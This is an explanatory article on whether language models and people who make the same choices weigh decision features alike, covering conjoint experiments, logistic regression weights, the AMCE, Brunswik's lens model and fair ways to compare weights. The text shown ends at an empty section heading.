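# When language models and people choose alike, do they decide for the same reasons? Evidence from regressions on features

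## What would it mean for a model and a person to decide in the same way?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. People can put most decisions into words, so they can ask a model which of two products to buy, whether a driverless car should swerve, or whether a bank should lend a stranger money. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have put many such questions to models and to people, and the answers often agree. But a model and a person can make the same choice for different reasons. To investigate this, researchers describe each case by a few features, such as the price of a product or the age of a patient. They then estimate from the choices how strongly each feature influences the model and the people, and compare the estimates.

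Two people can make mostly the same choices for different reasons. In an invented example, Irene and David judge loan applicants at a bank, knowing only each applicant's income and existing debt. Irene looks mainly at income and David mainly at debt. Of a hundred applicants last year, 46 earned well and owed little, and both lenders approved them. Another 44 earned little and owed a lot, and both refused them. Of the remaining ten, six earned well but owed a lot, so only Irene approved them, and four earned little and owed almost nothing, so only David approved them. The lenders agreed on 90 of the 100 applicants, and a manager who saw only their decisions would think that either could stand in for the other.

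Then the bank opens a branch next to a teaching hospital, and most of the new applicants are young doctors with good salaries and large student loans. Irene approves nearly all of them, and David approves hardly any. Neither has changed how they decide. They rarely disagreed last year because high income and low debt mostly went together among those applicants. If a language model had David's job, the manager would find it just as hard to tell from last year's lists whether the model could replace Irene.

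### Same choices, same weights, same process

A *feature*, called a cue in the psychology of judgment, is a property in the description of a case that may affect the decision, such as income or debt. A feature's *weight* is how strongly it affects a decider's choices. Researchers estimate it as a coefficient in a regression, which models the choices as a function of the features. *Choice agreement* is the share of cases in which two deciders pick the same option, which is 90 per cent for Irene and David. *Weight agreement* is how similar their two sets of weights are by a stated measure, often cosine similarity, which compares the proportions among the weights and ignores their overall size. The *decision process* is the series of steps a decider takes from the case description to the choice.

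Someone who says a model decides "like a person" may mean only that the two made the same choices in the cases tried. Irene and David easily meet that standard on last year's applicants.

Saying that the two have the same weights is a stronger claim, because weights also predict choices when the features appear in new combinations, as they did at the hospital branch. Irene and David do not have the same weights. Even equal weights do not guarantee equal choices. A colleague could weigh income and debt in the same proportions as David and still approve half as many people, because she sets a higher threshold.

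The strongest claim is that the model and the person use the same process. Suppose the bank hires Clara, who never weighs an applicant's features. She searches David's old files for the applicant who most resembles the new one and repeats what David decided. With enough files, her approvals will follow debt almost as closely as his do, and a regression will give her nearly the same weights. But she may well fail to judge an applicant unlike anyone in the files, whom David could still judge. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared the weights of language models with those of a court and of a bank. They treat a close match as a proxy for equivalent decision processes, not as direct evidence of them. One reason is that the weights cover only the features that somebody thought to code.

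A difference in how two deciders weigh features is more informative than a match. If a fair comparison finds such a difference, the two cannot be going through quite the same steps. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) make this distinction for shopping decisions in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*. A change of context shifted models' choices as it shifts people's, but often did not shift the feature weights in the same way.

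Something like the hospital branch has already happened to language models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of thirty moral scenarios. The correlation between people's ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 0.99 to 0.53. In one scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people rated this −2.36 on average, but 1.22 when the neighbour was replaced by an elderly mosquito. The model's rating barely moved, from −3.47 to −3.28. Newer models may well rate the two versions differently. Even so, if a study only uses the neighbour version, agreement between a model and people can't show whether the model's rating depends on who is shut out.

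### How researchers get a choice out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Schröder and colleagues compare this draw to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which more probable words take up more sides. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. To obtain a decision, a researcher writes a *prompt*, which is the text the model continues, so that the continuation contains the choice. A loan prompt might state the applicant's income and debt and end with an instruction to reply with only A for "approve" or B for "refuse".

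*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites studies in which the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the response all affected models' answers. Careful experimenters therefore show each pair of options in both orders.

The scores behind the probabilities go by the name of *logits*. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the logits of the two letters. If the model has to produce one of the two, the probability of A is

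$P(A) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that many models let the user choose. Say A leads B by one point. At a temperature of 1 the model picks A 73 per cent of the time, at 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at 2 only 62 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, A wins every time. Temperature therefore governs how consistently the model picks the favoured option, while the lead of A over B stays as it was.

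At temperature zero, a researcher gets one answer per case and cannot tell a near tie from a clear preference. To distinguish them, the researcher can either measure the gap between the logits, which is graded and takes only one query, or ask the same question many times at a higher temperature and count the answers. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran 100 sessions per model and condition at a temperature of 0.7, with nothing carried over between sessions, and treated each session as the equivalent of one participant.

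A session with a model may not be much like a human participant. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes two readings of the spread in a model's answers. It could be variation within a single subject, or each answer could be a draw from a whole population. People's answers tend to form several peaks, which point to subgroups that behave differently, whereas a model's answers usually cluster around one. To me, a hundred sessions with one model look somewhat more like one lender on a hundred mornings than like a hundred lenders.

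Researchers cannot always set the temperature or read the logits. Sun and colleagues could do neither for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they left both models out of their analysis of weights. Even setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer every time. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios three times each, and some verdicts changed between calls at that setting.

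Many recent models also have a *thinking mode*, in which they write a passage of text, the *reasoning trace*, before the answer. The trace becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can change the choice. It also makes the logits of the final letter less informative, because they depend on one particular trace and another run might produce a different one. The length of the trace varies widely between models. With light thinking settings, Madur counted an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Switching the mode on changed between 1 and 9 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model.

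The trace contains *stated reasons*, the features or arguments that a decider gives for a choice. These may be poor evidence of what drove the choice, so the trace may not be an accurate record of the decision process. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), GPT's justifications differed from people's even in tasks where their preferences matched.

### Whose decision the model gives

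A researcher can ask a model about the loan case in several ways. "Would you approve this loan?" asks for the model's own decision. "You are David, a 58-year-old loan officer who has lived through two recessions. Do you approve?" asks the model to answer as David. "Would David approve?" asks it to predict David's decision. All of these prompts may produce the letter A, and researchers often mix them up.

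A model's "own" decision is one made under a prompt that assigns it no particular person's point of view. The term implies nothing about whether the model has wishes or feelings. Such a prompt can still suggest a human role. The prompt in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tells the model that it is a participant in a decision-making study and should select the option it would prefer, so the model might answer as if it were a human participant.

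A role-play prompt usually contains a description of a person, the material to judge and the questions. In a more ambitious version, the "digital twin", researchers supply a real person's earlier survey answers or interviews. Prompts that ask a model to predict a person's choices can include much the same information. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), researchers gave two OpenAI models each participant's age, gender, education and income and asked them to predict that participant's choices between lotteries.

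The tasks need different tests. If the model decides for itself, comparing its weights with people's shows whether the two are alike. If it plays a role, it should be compared with people who fit the description, and it can get their general tendency right while missing what matters to them, as it did with the personas in *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025). If it predicts David's approvals, it should put most of the weight on debt, however it would judge the applicants itself. A model can therefore forecast David very well and still decide like Irene. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, add that forecasting an average, reproducing one individual's answers and reproducing the relations among judgments are separate problems, each with its own standard of success.

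Some prompts combine making a choice with predicting a person's choice. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) instructs the model to act as a participant and to predict what that participant would decide. Even a prompt that asks for only one of these may not keep them separate. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits better, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. Yet when the experimenters asked for the models' own preferences, the models leaned towards Tenits, so information about people's choices had affected the models' answers about their own.

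Several groups need to know which of the claims holds. Some researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants, and companies already sell "AI participants" for market research. Both want answers to questions that nobody has yet put to people, and past agreement in choices is only a weak guarantee that a model will answer those as people would. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human samples had shown none. An organisation that delegates decisions to a model wants it to apply the organisation's own policy to next year's applicants, and Weller and Barkett warn that a model can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. Auditors worry that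 two equally accurate credit-scoring systems may give very different weight to an applicant's sex or nationality. They can rarely see inside a commercial model, but they can estimate how much weight it gives each feature from the cases it received and the decisions it returned.

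## How does a regression show what drives a decision?

The bank manager could not learn from last year's lists whether a lender looks at income or at debt, but she can find out by writing files for invented applicants, giving good salaries to those with large debts as often as to those with small ones. She then shows the same files to Irene and to a language model, and uses their choices to estimate how much each feature counts for each of them. Market researchers have studied customers this way since the 1970s, and researchers who study language models follow much the same steps.

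### Building the cases

A *conjoint experiment* describes options by several independently varied features. It begins with a list of features and the values, or *levels*, each can take. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) applied the method to voting and to attitudes towards immigrants. In the voting experiment, 311 Americans chose between invented candidates for president. The candidates varied in religion, education, profession, income, ethnicity, age, gender and whether they had served in the military. Six of these features had six levels each and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. The respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. That was enough because a computer drew every feature of every candidate at random and independently of the rest, so rich candidates were on average no older and no more religious than poor ones.

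If features don't vary independently, a researcher cannot separate their effects. Hainmueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers changed the immigrant in a news article from a Russian to a Mexican by altering his face, name and country of origin. Readers associate all three with education, language and religion, so the change in their attitudes could have come from any of these characteristics.

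Full independence also produces absurd cases, such as a research scientist who never went to school. In the immigration experiment, the researchers therefore allowed highly skilled occupations only for immigrants with at least two years of college. As a result, they can compare a doctor with a less skilled worker only among immigrants with that much education.

The people and the model then need to see the same cases. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) reran six published conjoint studies with language models. Each prompt gave one human respondent's demographic details, then the pairs that person had seen. The five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes matched the direction of an effect but did poorly on its exact size and on differences between groups of respondents. The original studies are well known,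 so the models may have been trained on the results. This should have made their choices look more like people's, so Hung and colleagues treat the agreement they found as an upper bound.

People in such an experiment normally have to choose, but a model may decline. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) asked models which people a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 gave a clear choice in about 80 per cent of the scenarios, but a larger version almost never did. Takemoto excluded the unclear answers, as most researchers would. But if a model declines mostly when children are at risk, the features of the remaining scenarios no longer vary independently, and the estimates can be wrong.

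The standard analysis also assumes that earlier pairs don't affect later answers and that the order of the two options doesn't matter. With a model, a researcher can prevent carryover by starting a new session for every pair, and can balance out order effects by showing each pair in both orders.

### From choices to weights

The researcher turns each pair into numbers. For a quantity such as income, the number is A's income minus B's. For a yes-or-no feature such as military service, it is 1 if only A served, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both or neither did. A feature whose levels have no natural order, such as profession, needs a separate variable for every level except one, which serves as the baseline.

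Call the difference between A and B on feature $f$ $d_f$ and its weight $b_f$. The *logistic* choice model is

$P(\text{choose A}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(b_0 + \sum_f b_f d_f)\right)}$

The constant $b_0$ captures any leaning towards the option labelled A, whatever its features. The formula adds this constant to a weighted sum of the differences and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The same formula turns the logits of the letters A and B into probabilities, with the gap between the logits in place of the total.

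Suppose a lender can make only one loan and must choose between two applicants. With income and debt in units of £10,000, the lender's weights are 1.0 for income and −0.5 for debt, and the lender doesn't favour either label.

| Applicant A compared with applicant B | Income difference | Debt difference | Weighted sum | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £10,000 more, owes the same | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
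| Earns £10,000 more, owes £20,000 more | 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Earns £10,000 more, owes £40,000 more | 1 | 4 | −1.0 | 27% |

The row at 50 per cent gives the lender's *trade-off ratio*, which is one weight divided by another. An extra £10,000 of income makes up for £20,000 of extra debt.

In a real study, researchers know the choices and calculate the weights from them. The formula implies that the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equals the constant plus the weighted sum. Suppose the lender sees a hundred pairs in which A earns £10,000 more and owes the same, and picks A 73 times. The weight of income is therefore the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. In another hundred pairs, A also owes £40,000 more, and the lender picks A 27 times. The logarithm of 27/73 is about −1.0. Income still contributes 1.0, so the four units of debt must contribute −2.0, or −0.5 each.

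Experimenters rarely have a hundred choices for each combination, so software uses all the cases at once to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable. With many features and few cases, some weights can come out far too large by chance. Weller and Barkett used *ridge* regression, which penalizes large weights and so pulls poorly supported ones towards zero.

The size of a weight depends on the unit used to measure the feature. If income were measured in units of £1,000, its weight would be 0.1, even though the lender would decide in the same way. The size also depends on how consistently the decider chooses, since someone with the same priorities who chooses more erratically gets smaller weights on every feature.

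A regression with enough features can fit any set of choices, including their accidents, so researchers test it on cases they didn't use to fit it. In *five-fold cross-validation*, they split the cases into five parts, estimate the weights on four, predict the choices in the fifth, and repeat this until they have predicted every part. Weller and Barkett did this for German credit applicants described by 20 features. They report the AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen applicant whom the decider rated a good risk above one rated a bad risk. Guessing would score 0.5. The regression scored 0.78 for the bank's own ratings and between 0.91 and 0.94 for the ratings of five language models. The bank's ratings must have depended more on things that the 20 features leave out, or on combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express. The regression weights therefore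 explain the bank's decisions less completely than they explain the models' decisions.

### When a weight depends on the context

The formula so far gives each feature one weight for all occasions. But a lender may care about debt in general and hardly mind it in a young doctor, whose salary will soon rise. To detect this, a researcher adds an *interaction term*, which is a feature difference multiplied by a marker for the context. Let $c$ be 1 when both applicants are doctors and 0 when neither is. The sum inside the formula becomes

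$b_0 + b_{\text{income}} d_{\text{income}} + b_{\text{debt}} d_{\text{debt}} + b_{\text{int}}\, c\, d_{\text{debt}}$

For ordinary applicants $c$ is 0, so the last term disappears and debt has its usual weight of −0.5. If $b_{\text{int}}$ is 0.4, the weight of debt among doctors is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. In the earlier pair, where A earns £10,000 more and owes £40,000 more, the lender picks A 27 per cent of the time if both are shopkeepers and 65 per cent if both are doctors. A regression without the interaction term would give a single debt weight between −0.5 and −0.1, which would not describe how the lender treats either group. If the estimate of $b_{\text{int}}$ is close to zero and fairly precise, the researcher can conclude that being a doctor makes little difference to how much debt counts.

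Features can also interact. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) gives a logistic model with a coefficient for every level of every feature and another for every pair of levels from different features. For the presidential candidates, the model needs 32 coefficients for the separate features, leaving out the baseline levels, and another 436 for the pairs, which is a lot to estimate from 1,733 choices. Researchers usually include only a few interactions that they have a reason to expect, so they can miss the ones they did not think of.

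### The average marginal component effect

Many conjoint studies report a different quantity, the *average marginal component effect* or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. It is the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its features changes from level $t_0$ to level $t_1$. Let $s$ stand for everything else in the pair, that is, the option's other features and all the features of its rival, and let $p(s)$ be the share of pairs in which $s$ occurs. Then

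$\text{AMCE}(t_1, t_0) = \sum_s \left[P(\text{chosen} \mid t_1, s) - P(\text{chosen} \mid t_0, s)\right] p(s)$

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of income is how much likelier an applicant is to get the loan when rich than when poor, averaged over every combination of the applicant's other features and the rival's features. No lender could judge every combination, but if a computer drew the features independently, the researcher can estimate the AMCE by subtracting the share of poor applicants chosen from the share of rich ones. If lenders chose 60 per cent of the rich applicants they saw and 45 per cent of the poor ones, the estimate is 15 percentage points.

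An AMCE depends on the cases as well as the decider, whereas a logistic weight depends only on the decider, at least if the formula is right. For example, suppose applicant A's income rises by £10,000 and the lender has the same weights as before, 1.0 and −0.5. If A and B were level, the probability of choosing A goes from 50 to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 points. If they earned the same but A already owed £60,000 less, it goes from 95 to 98 per cent, a gain of 3, because A was nearly certain to win anyway. The same lender would therefore have an AMCE of 13 points in an experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and 23 in one with only level pairs. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could produce the effect they want by choosing convenient cases. They recommend making all combinations of features equally common unless there is a good reason not to, such as matching the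 mix of real politicians.

However, the AMCE requires no assumption about how people decide. It is a correct average whether they add up weighted features, look at one feature and use the rest to break ties, or take the first option that seems good enough. The logistic formula can be wrong for some of these people, and its weights can then mislead. The AMCE may have remained popular because it doesn't require such an assumption. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still counts it among the quantities that conjoint studies most often estimate.

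The AMCE can hide strong preferences because it averages over respondents. If fifty lenders favour applicants from the countryside and fifty favour applicants from the city just as strongly, the AMCE of living in the countryside is zero, although all hundred care where an applicant lives. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) raises this problem about the presidential candidates. The original conclusion from the AMCEs was that a candidate's income did not matter much and that ethnicity mattered even less, but those averages could also result from strong preferences that cancel out. A researcher can look for such preferences by computing the AMCE separately for groups of respondents, provided the survey recorded the characteristic that divides the groups.

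People's opposing preferences can cancel out in an AMCE, which matters when comparing a group of people with a single model. If the model has a large AMCE for ethnicity and people have a small one, people may care less about ethnicity than the model does, or they may care as much but disagree among themselves about which ethnicity to prefer.

### Lenses and captured policies

The idea of describing a judge by a set of weights is older than conjoint experiments. In 1952 the psychologist Egon Brunswik published his *lens model*, in which people use cues they can observe to judge things they cannot observe directly. A forecaster, for example, predicts tomorrow's rain from today's temperature, pressure and cloud. These cues act as a lens between the forecaster and the weather, related to the forecast on one side and to the actual weather on the other. Good forecasters weight each cue roughly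 according to how well it predicts the weather.

In 1964 Kenneth Hammond, Carolyn Hursch and Frederick Todd turned the scheme into statistics in a study of clinical judgment. They fitted two regressions on the same cues, one for the judgments and one for the outcomes. Ledyard Tucker published the usual form of the resulting equation that year:

$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1 - R_e^2)(1 - R_s^2)}$

Here $r_a$, the judge's *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes, and $R_s$ measures how well another weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judgments. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, and $C$ is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. If $C$ is zero, achievement can be low only because the cues predict the outcome poorly, the judge weighs them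 wrongly, or the judge applies the weights inconsistently.

Researchers who wanted to know only how a judge decides could leave out the outcomes and just regress the judgments on the cues. This method is called *policy capturing*. A cue's weight is the expected change in a rating when that cue rises by one unit. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) found that these weights, in their original units, did not change significantly when the correlations between cues changed, though it tested only 14 people. Conjoint analysis developed separately, from mathematical work by Luce and Tukey in 1964 that Green and Rao applied to consumers in 1971.

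*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 sets of judgments from 78 works, almost 320,000 judgments in all. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different collection, with 249 sets from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, $R_s$ averaged 0.80, so a weighted sum of a few cues accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in a person's judgments in a typical study ($0.80^2 = 0.64$). The weights also suited the task fairly well, with an average $G$ of 0.81. $G$ was higher in tasks with two or three cues (0.88) than in tasks with more (0.71).

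People's achievement averaged 0.55. It would have averaged about 0.64 if each judge had applied the weights from their own regression without lapses, so an equation fitted to a person's judgments tends to predict the outcome better than the person does. Both this result and the value of $R_s$ probably make the equations look slightly better than they are, since most people made fewer than a hundred judgments and the regressions were not tested on new ones. The values behind these averages also varied widely, and some sets came close to the lowest or highest possible values.

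To compare a person with a language model, researchers replace the outcome used in earlier studies with the model's decisions. Smith and colleagues made a similar substitution with human deciders in 2003, when they compared guidelines for treating depression with individual doctors' prescriptions. Weller and Barkett modelled their comparison on that study. Petrasch's *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments* extends the lens model to people and language models that judge the same texts and photographs.

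### Where the features come from

A regression gives weights only to the features someone puts into it. In a conjoint experiment, the experimenter chooses them. Takemoto used nine features from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about driverless cars. They included the number of people at risk, their age and whether they were obeying the law. The experimenter knows each feature's value exactly because the computer set it, but the list may omit what the decider responds to, such as the wording. The models took only text, so Takemoto gave them fuller descriptions than people had seen in the original survey, and described pedestrians who crossed on red as "flouting the law". A model that reacts to the word "flouting" gets the same weight for lawfulness as one that reacts to the red light.

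Existing cases, such as court files or stories, come without a list of features, so someone has to identify them from the text. People who do this may overlook features or disagree about what a text contains. Karelaia and Hogarth found that $C$ averaged 0.03 in studies that gave judges the cues and 0.13 in studies where judges had to identify the cues themselves. They infer from this difference that the judges were using information that the investigators had left out. The selection of cases may also bias the estimates. *MoCa* (2023) warns of this for its own AMCEs for people and models, which it computed from a collection of stories that psychologists had written for earlier experiments.

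Hiring people to code thousands of documents is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. This can make a study circular if it then uses those features to explain the same model's decisions. A model that misreads a case while coding it will probably misread it the same way while deciding it. Its decisions will then fit the coded features better than those of a model that read the case correctly, even if both models give the features the same weights.

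Weller and Barkett had GPT-5.4-mini code 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, using 45 yes-or-no features. They then compared the weights that ten models gave these features with the court's. GPT-5.4-mini's own weights were closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.844, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Having coded the cases itself may have raised its score, but I doubt that explains much of the match, because Grok 4.1 Fast, from another company, reached 0.842, while GPT-5.4-nano, from the same family as the coder, came last with −0.211. The researchers could test this by having lawyers code a sample of the cases and then estimating the weights again.

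A language model can also propose the features. Someone could simply show it all the texts and ask what distinguishes them, but models tend to miss things in very long inputs. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, instead show a model two texts at a time. The model names the features on which the two differ and says which text has more of each. A second call to a model groups the differently worded answers into a common list. A statistical model then gives every text a score on every feature. It assumes that the language model is likelier to mention a feature when the two texts differ more on it, and that the text with the higher score usually wins the comparison. For a feature that the model mentions, the probability that it favours the text it saw first is

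$\dfrac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\Delta + \beta))}$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\beta$ is a leaning towards whichever text came first. This is again the logistic choice formula, with the scores as the unknowns.

To test the method, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a job at Google and planted 16 relevant features in them, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. Their pairwise method recovered all 16 features for $3.45, while GPT-5.4, reading all the letters at once, recovered 13 for 26 cents. The test may have been easy, since a language model wrote the letters and stated the features in the text.

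Arguments between real people are harder to predict. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. From 300 exchanges, the method found 29 features of replies, including concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. Arnaudo and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression on these features and tested it on 800 new pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the user and one that had not. It picked the persuasive reply 62.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 63.8 per cent with 3,205 features that earlier researchers had designed by hand, and 59.3 per cent with the length of the reply alone. Each of these figures is uncertain by more than three points in either direction, so the 29 features may be only slightly better than counting words. The list also includes only features that a language model noticed and could name. If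 people respond to something that models do not mention, the list will omit it, and a regression on that list could make people and models look more alike than they are.

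## How can human and model weights be compared fairly?

After estimating weights for people and for a model, researchers still have to judge how similar those weights are. The example of Irene and David showed that choices can match even when the weights behind them differ. In simple cases, researchers can calculate how often this happens.

### Different weights, similar choices

Suppose Irene and David each give every applicant a score and approve those who score above average. Irene's score depends only on income. David's depends only on debt, and less debt earns a higher score. Neither ever makes a slip. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal, which means that they follow the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with mean zero and correlation $r$. The share of applicants on whom the lenders agree is then

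$1 - \dfrac{\arccos r}{\pi}$

This result is called Sheppard's formula, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives it geometrically. If we put both scores on the same scale and call Irene's $x$, David's is $rx + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,y$, where $y$ is a second normal variable, independent of $x$. Plotting each applicant at the point $(x, y)$ gives a round cloud. Each lender approves everyone on one side of a straight line through the cloud's centre, and the two lines cross at an angle of $\arccos r$. The lenders disagree only about applicants in two opposite wedges between the lines. Because the cloud is round, these wedges contain a fraction $\arccos r / \pi$ of the applicants.

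If the scores correlate at 0.9, Irene and David agree on 86 per cent of applicants, even though they use no feature in common. They agree on 67 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, and on 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance, if income and debt are independent. Among the young doctors, high incomes go with large debts, so the correlation is negative. If it were −0.5, they would agree on 33 per cent.

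The formula assumes that each lender approves half the applicants. Agreement can be higher if both approve nearly everyone. Two lenders who each approve 90 per cent of applicants, on unrelated grounds, agree on 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate therefore means little unless the study also reports how often each decision-maker said yes.

Psychologists have found the same effect of correlated features in experiments with people. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews a long series of studies in which experimenters trained two people to judge the same cases by different features, then asked them to reach joint decisions. In a 1975 study by Berndt Brehmer, pairs agreed more when the features were correlated than when they were independent, even though they had done less to bring their policies closer. Researchers call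 agreement between people whose policies differ "false agreement".

### Similar weights, modest agreement

The opposite can also happen. Tucker's lens model equation applies to two judges of the same cases if the second judge takes the place of the outcome:

$r = G R_1 R_2 + C\sqrt{1 - R_1^2}\sqrt{1 - R_2^2}$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' ratings, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well a weighted sum of the features reproduces each judge's ratings. As before, $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings that the sums leave unexplained.

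Suppose a person has an $R$ of 0.7 and a model has an $R$ of 0.95. Their policies are similar, with a $G$ of 0.9, and $C$ is zero. The correlation between their ratings is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.60. If both applied their policies perfectly consistently, it would be 0.9. For yes-or-no decisions of the kind Sheppard's formula describes, these correlations correspond to agreement on about 70 and 86 per cent of cases. If only the person were perfectly consistent, they would agree on about 83 per cent.

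Brehmer saw this in his experiments too. As the two people discussed cases, their policies grew more alike, but they still disagreed almost as much as before. Dhami and Olsson explain that people gave up their old policy faster than they adopted the new one, so they became less consistent while they were switching.

$C$ is harder to interpret. If it were 0.5 in the example, the second term would add 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.31, or about 0.11, to the correlation. A clearly positive $C$ suggests that both judges respond to something missing from the list of features, or combine the listed features in a similar way that a weighted sum cannot express. A $C$ near zero is less informative, because the judges may each be using different things that the list omits, or one of them may have little unexplained variation.

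$G$ depends on the cases as well as on how closely the weights agree. If income and low debt correlate at 0.9, Irene and David have a $G$ of 0.9, even though the cosine similarity of their weights is zero. The two measures are equal only when the features are independent and equally spread out.

None of these correlations measures how strict a judge is. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, point out that the lens model equation leaves out differences between the judges' averages. Cosine similarity also leaves them out when researchers compute it without the constant $b_0$. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 per cent of applicants a good risk, while GPT-5.4-mini gave that rating to 68 per cent of the same applicants. That difference could matter more to a loan applicant than how either model weighs employment against housing.

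### Decision noise and the size of the weights

*Decision noise* is variation in a decider's choices that the features do not explain. More noise moves logistic weights closer to zero, because each weight is in effect the feature's importance divided by the amount of noise.

Suppose a person has weights of 1 and 0.5 on two desirable features, and a model has weights of 5 and 2.5. For both, one unit of the first feature is worth two units of the second, so the features have the same relative importance. But if one option is a unit better on the first feature and the options are otherwise equal, the person chooses it 73 per cent of the time and the model 99 per cent.

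The same model can produce different regression weights at different sampling temperatures. The temperature divides the gap between the logits of A and B, so lowering it from 1 to 0.2 multiplies every weight by five. If a study compares raw weights, changing the temperature alone can make a model look more or less like people.

The usual similarity measures give very different results for this pair. The AMCEs below are calculated for a hypothetical experiment in which two yes-or-no features vary independently and "yes" and "no" are equally common.

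| Measure | Person (1, 0.5) compared with model (5, 2.5) |
|---|---|
| Trade-off ratio | 2 for both |
| Cosine similarity | 1, the highest possible value |
| Euclidean distance | 4.5, where 0 would mean equal weights |
| Average marginal component effects | 23 and 11 points for the person, 48 and 23 points for the model |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. Both this distance and the AMCEs make the deciders look far apart, although they differ only in noise. Trade-off ratios and cosine similarity are therefore better for testing whether a model has the same priorities as people. But if the model is to stand in for human participants, the noise matters too, because a model that almost always chooses the better option does not represent well people who choose it 73 per cent of the time.

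However, cosine similarity depends on the units in which each feature is measured. Suppose one decider has weights of 1 and 0.5 and another has weights of 0.5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.80. If the researcher measures the first feature in units a tenth as large, its weights become 0.1 and 0.05, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.99, although the choices are the same. Researchers can avoid this by standardizing the features (measuring each in units of its spread across the cases), as Weller and Barkett did. Trade-off ratios can be compared in any units, as long as both deciders' ratios use the same units, but they become very unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero.

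Comparing weights with two measures can reveal a difference that one measure would miss. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how 4,307 Americans divided a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They gave five language models each person's characteristics, such as age, education and earnings, and asked them to divide the day. The features here describe the person rather than the options, and the weights show how each characteristic shifts time towards an activity. GPT-4o's weights differed from the human ones by 0.128 on average and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.126, so by this measure the two models were about equally close to people. But GPT-4o's cosine similarity to the human weights was positive for all three activities that had their own weights, while DeepSeek-V3's was negative for work and sleep, which means that its pattern of weights for those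 two activities tended to be opposite to the human pattern.

Researchers can also test whether a person and a model differ only in noise. They fit one regression to both sets of choices, using the same weights for each but multiplying all of the model's weights by a single number. They then fit a separate regression to each set. If the separate regressions predict new choices no better than the shared one, there is little evidence that the person and the model differ in anything but noise.

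### When a model hardly ever wavers

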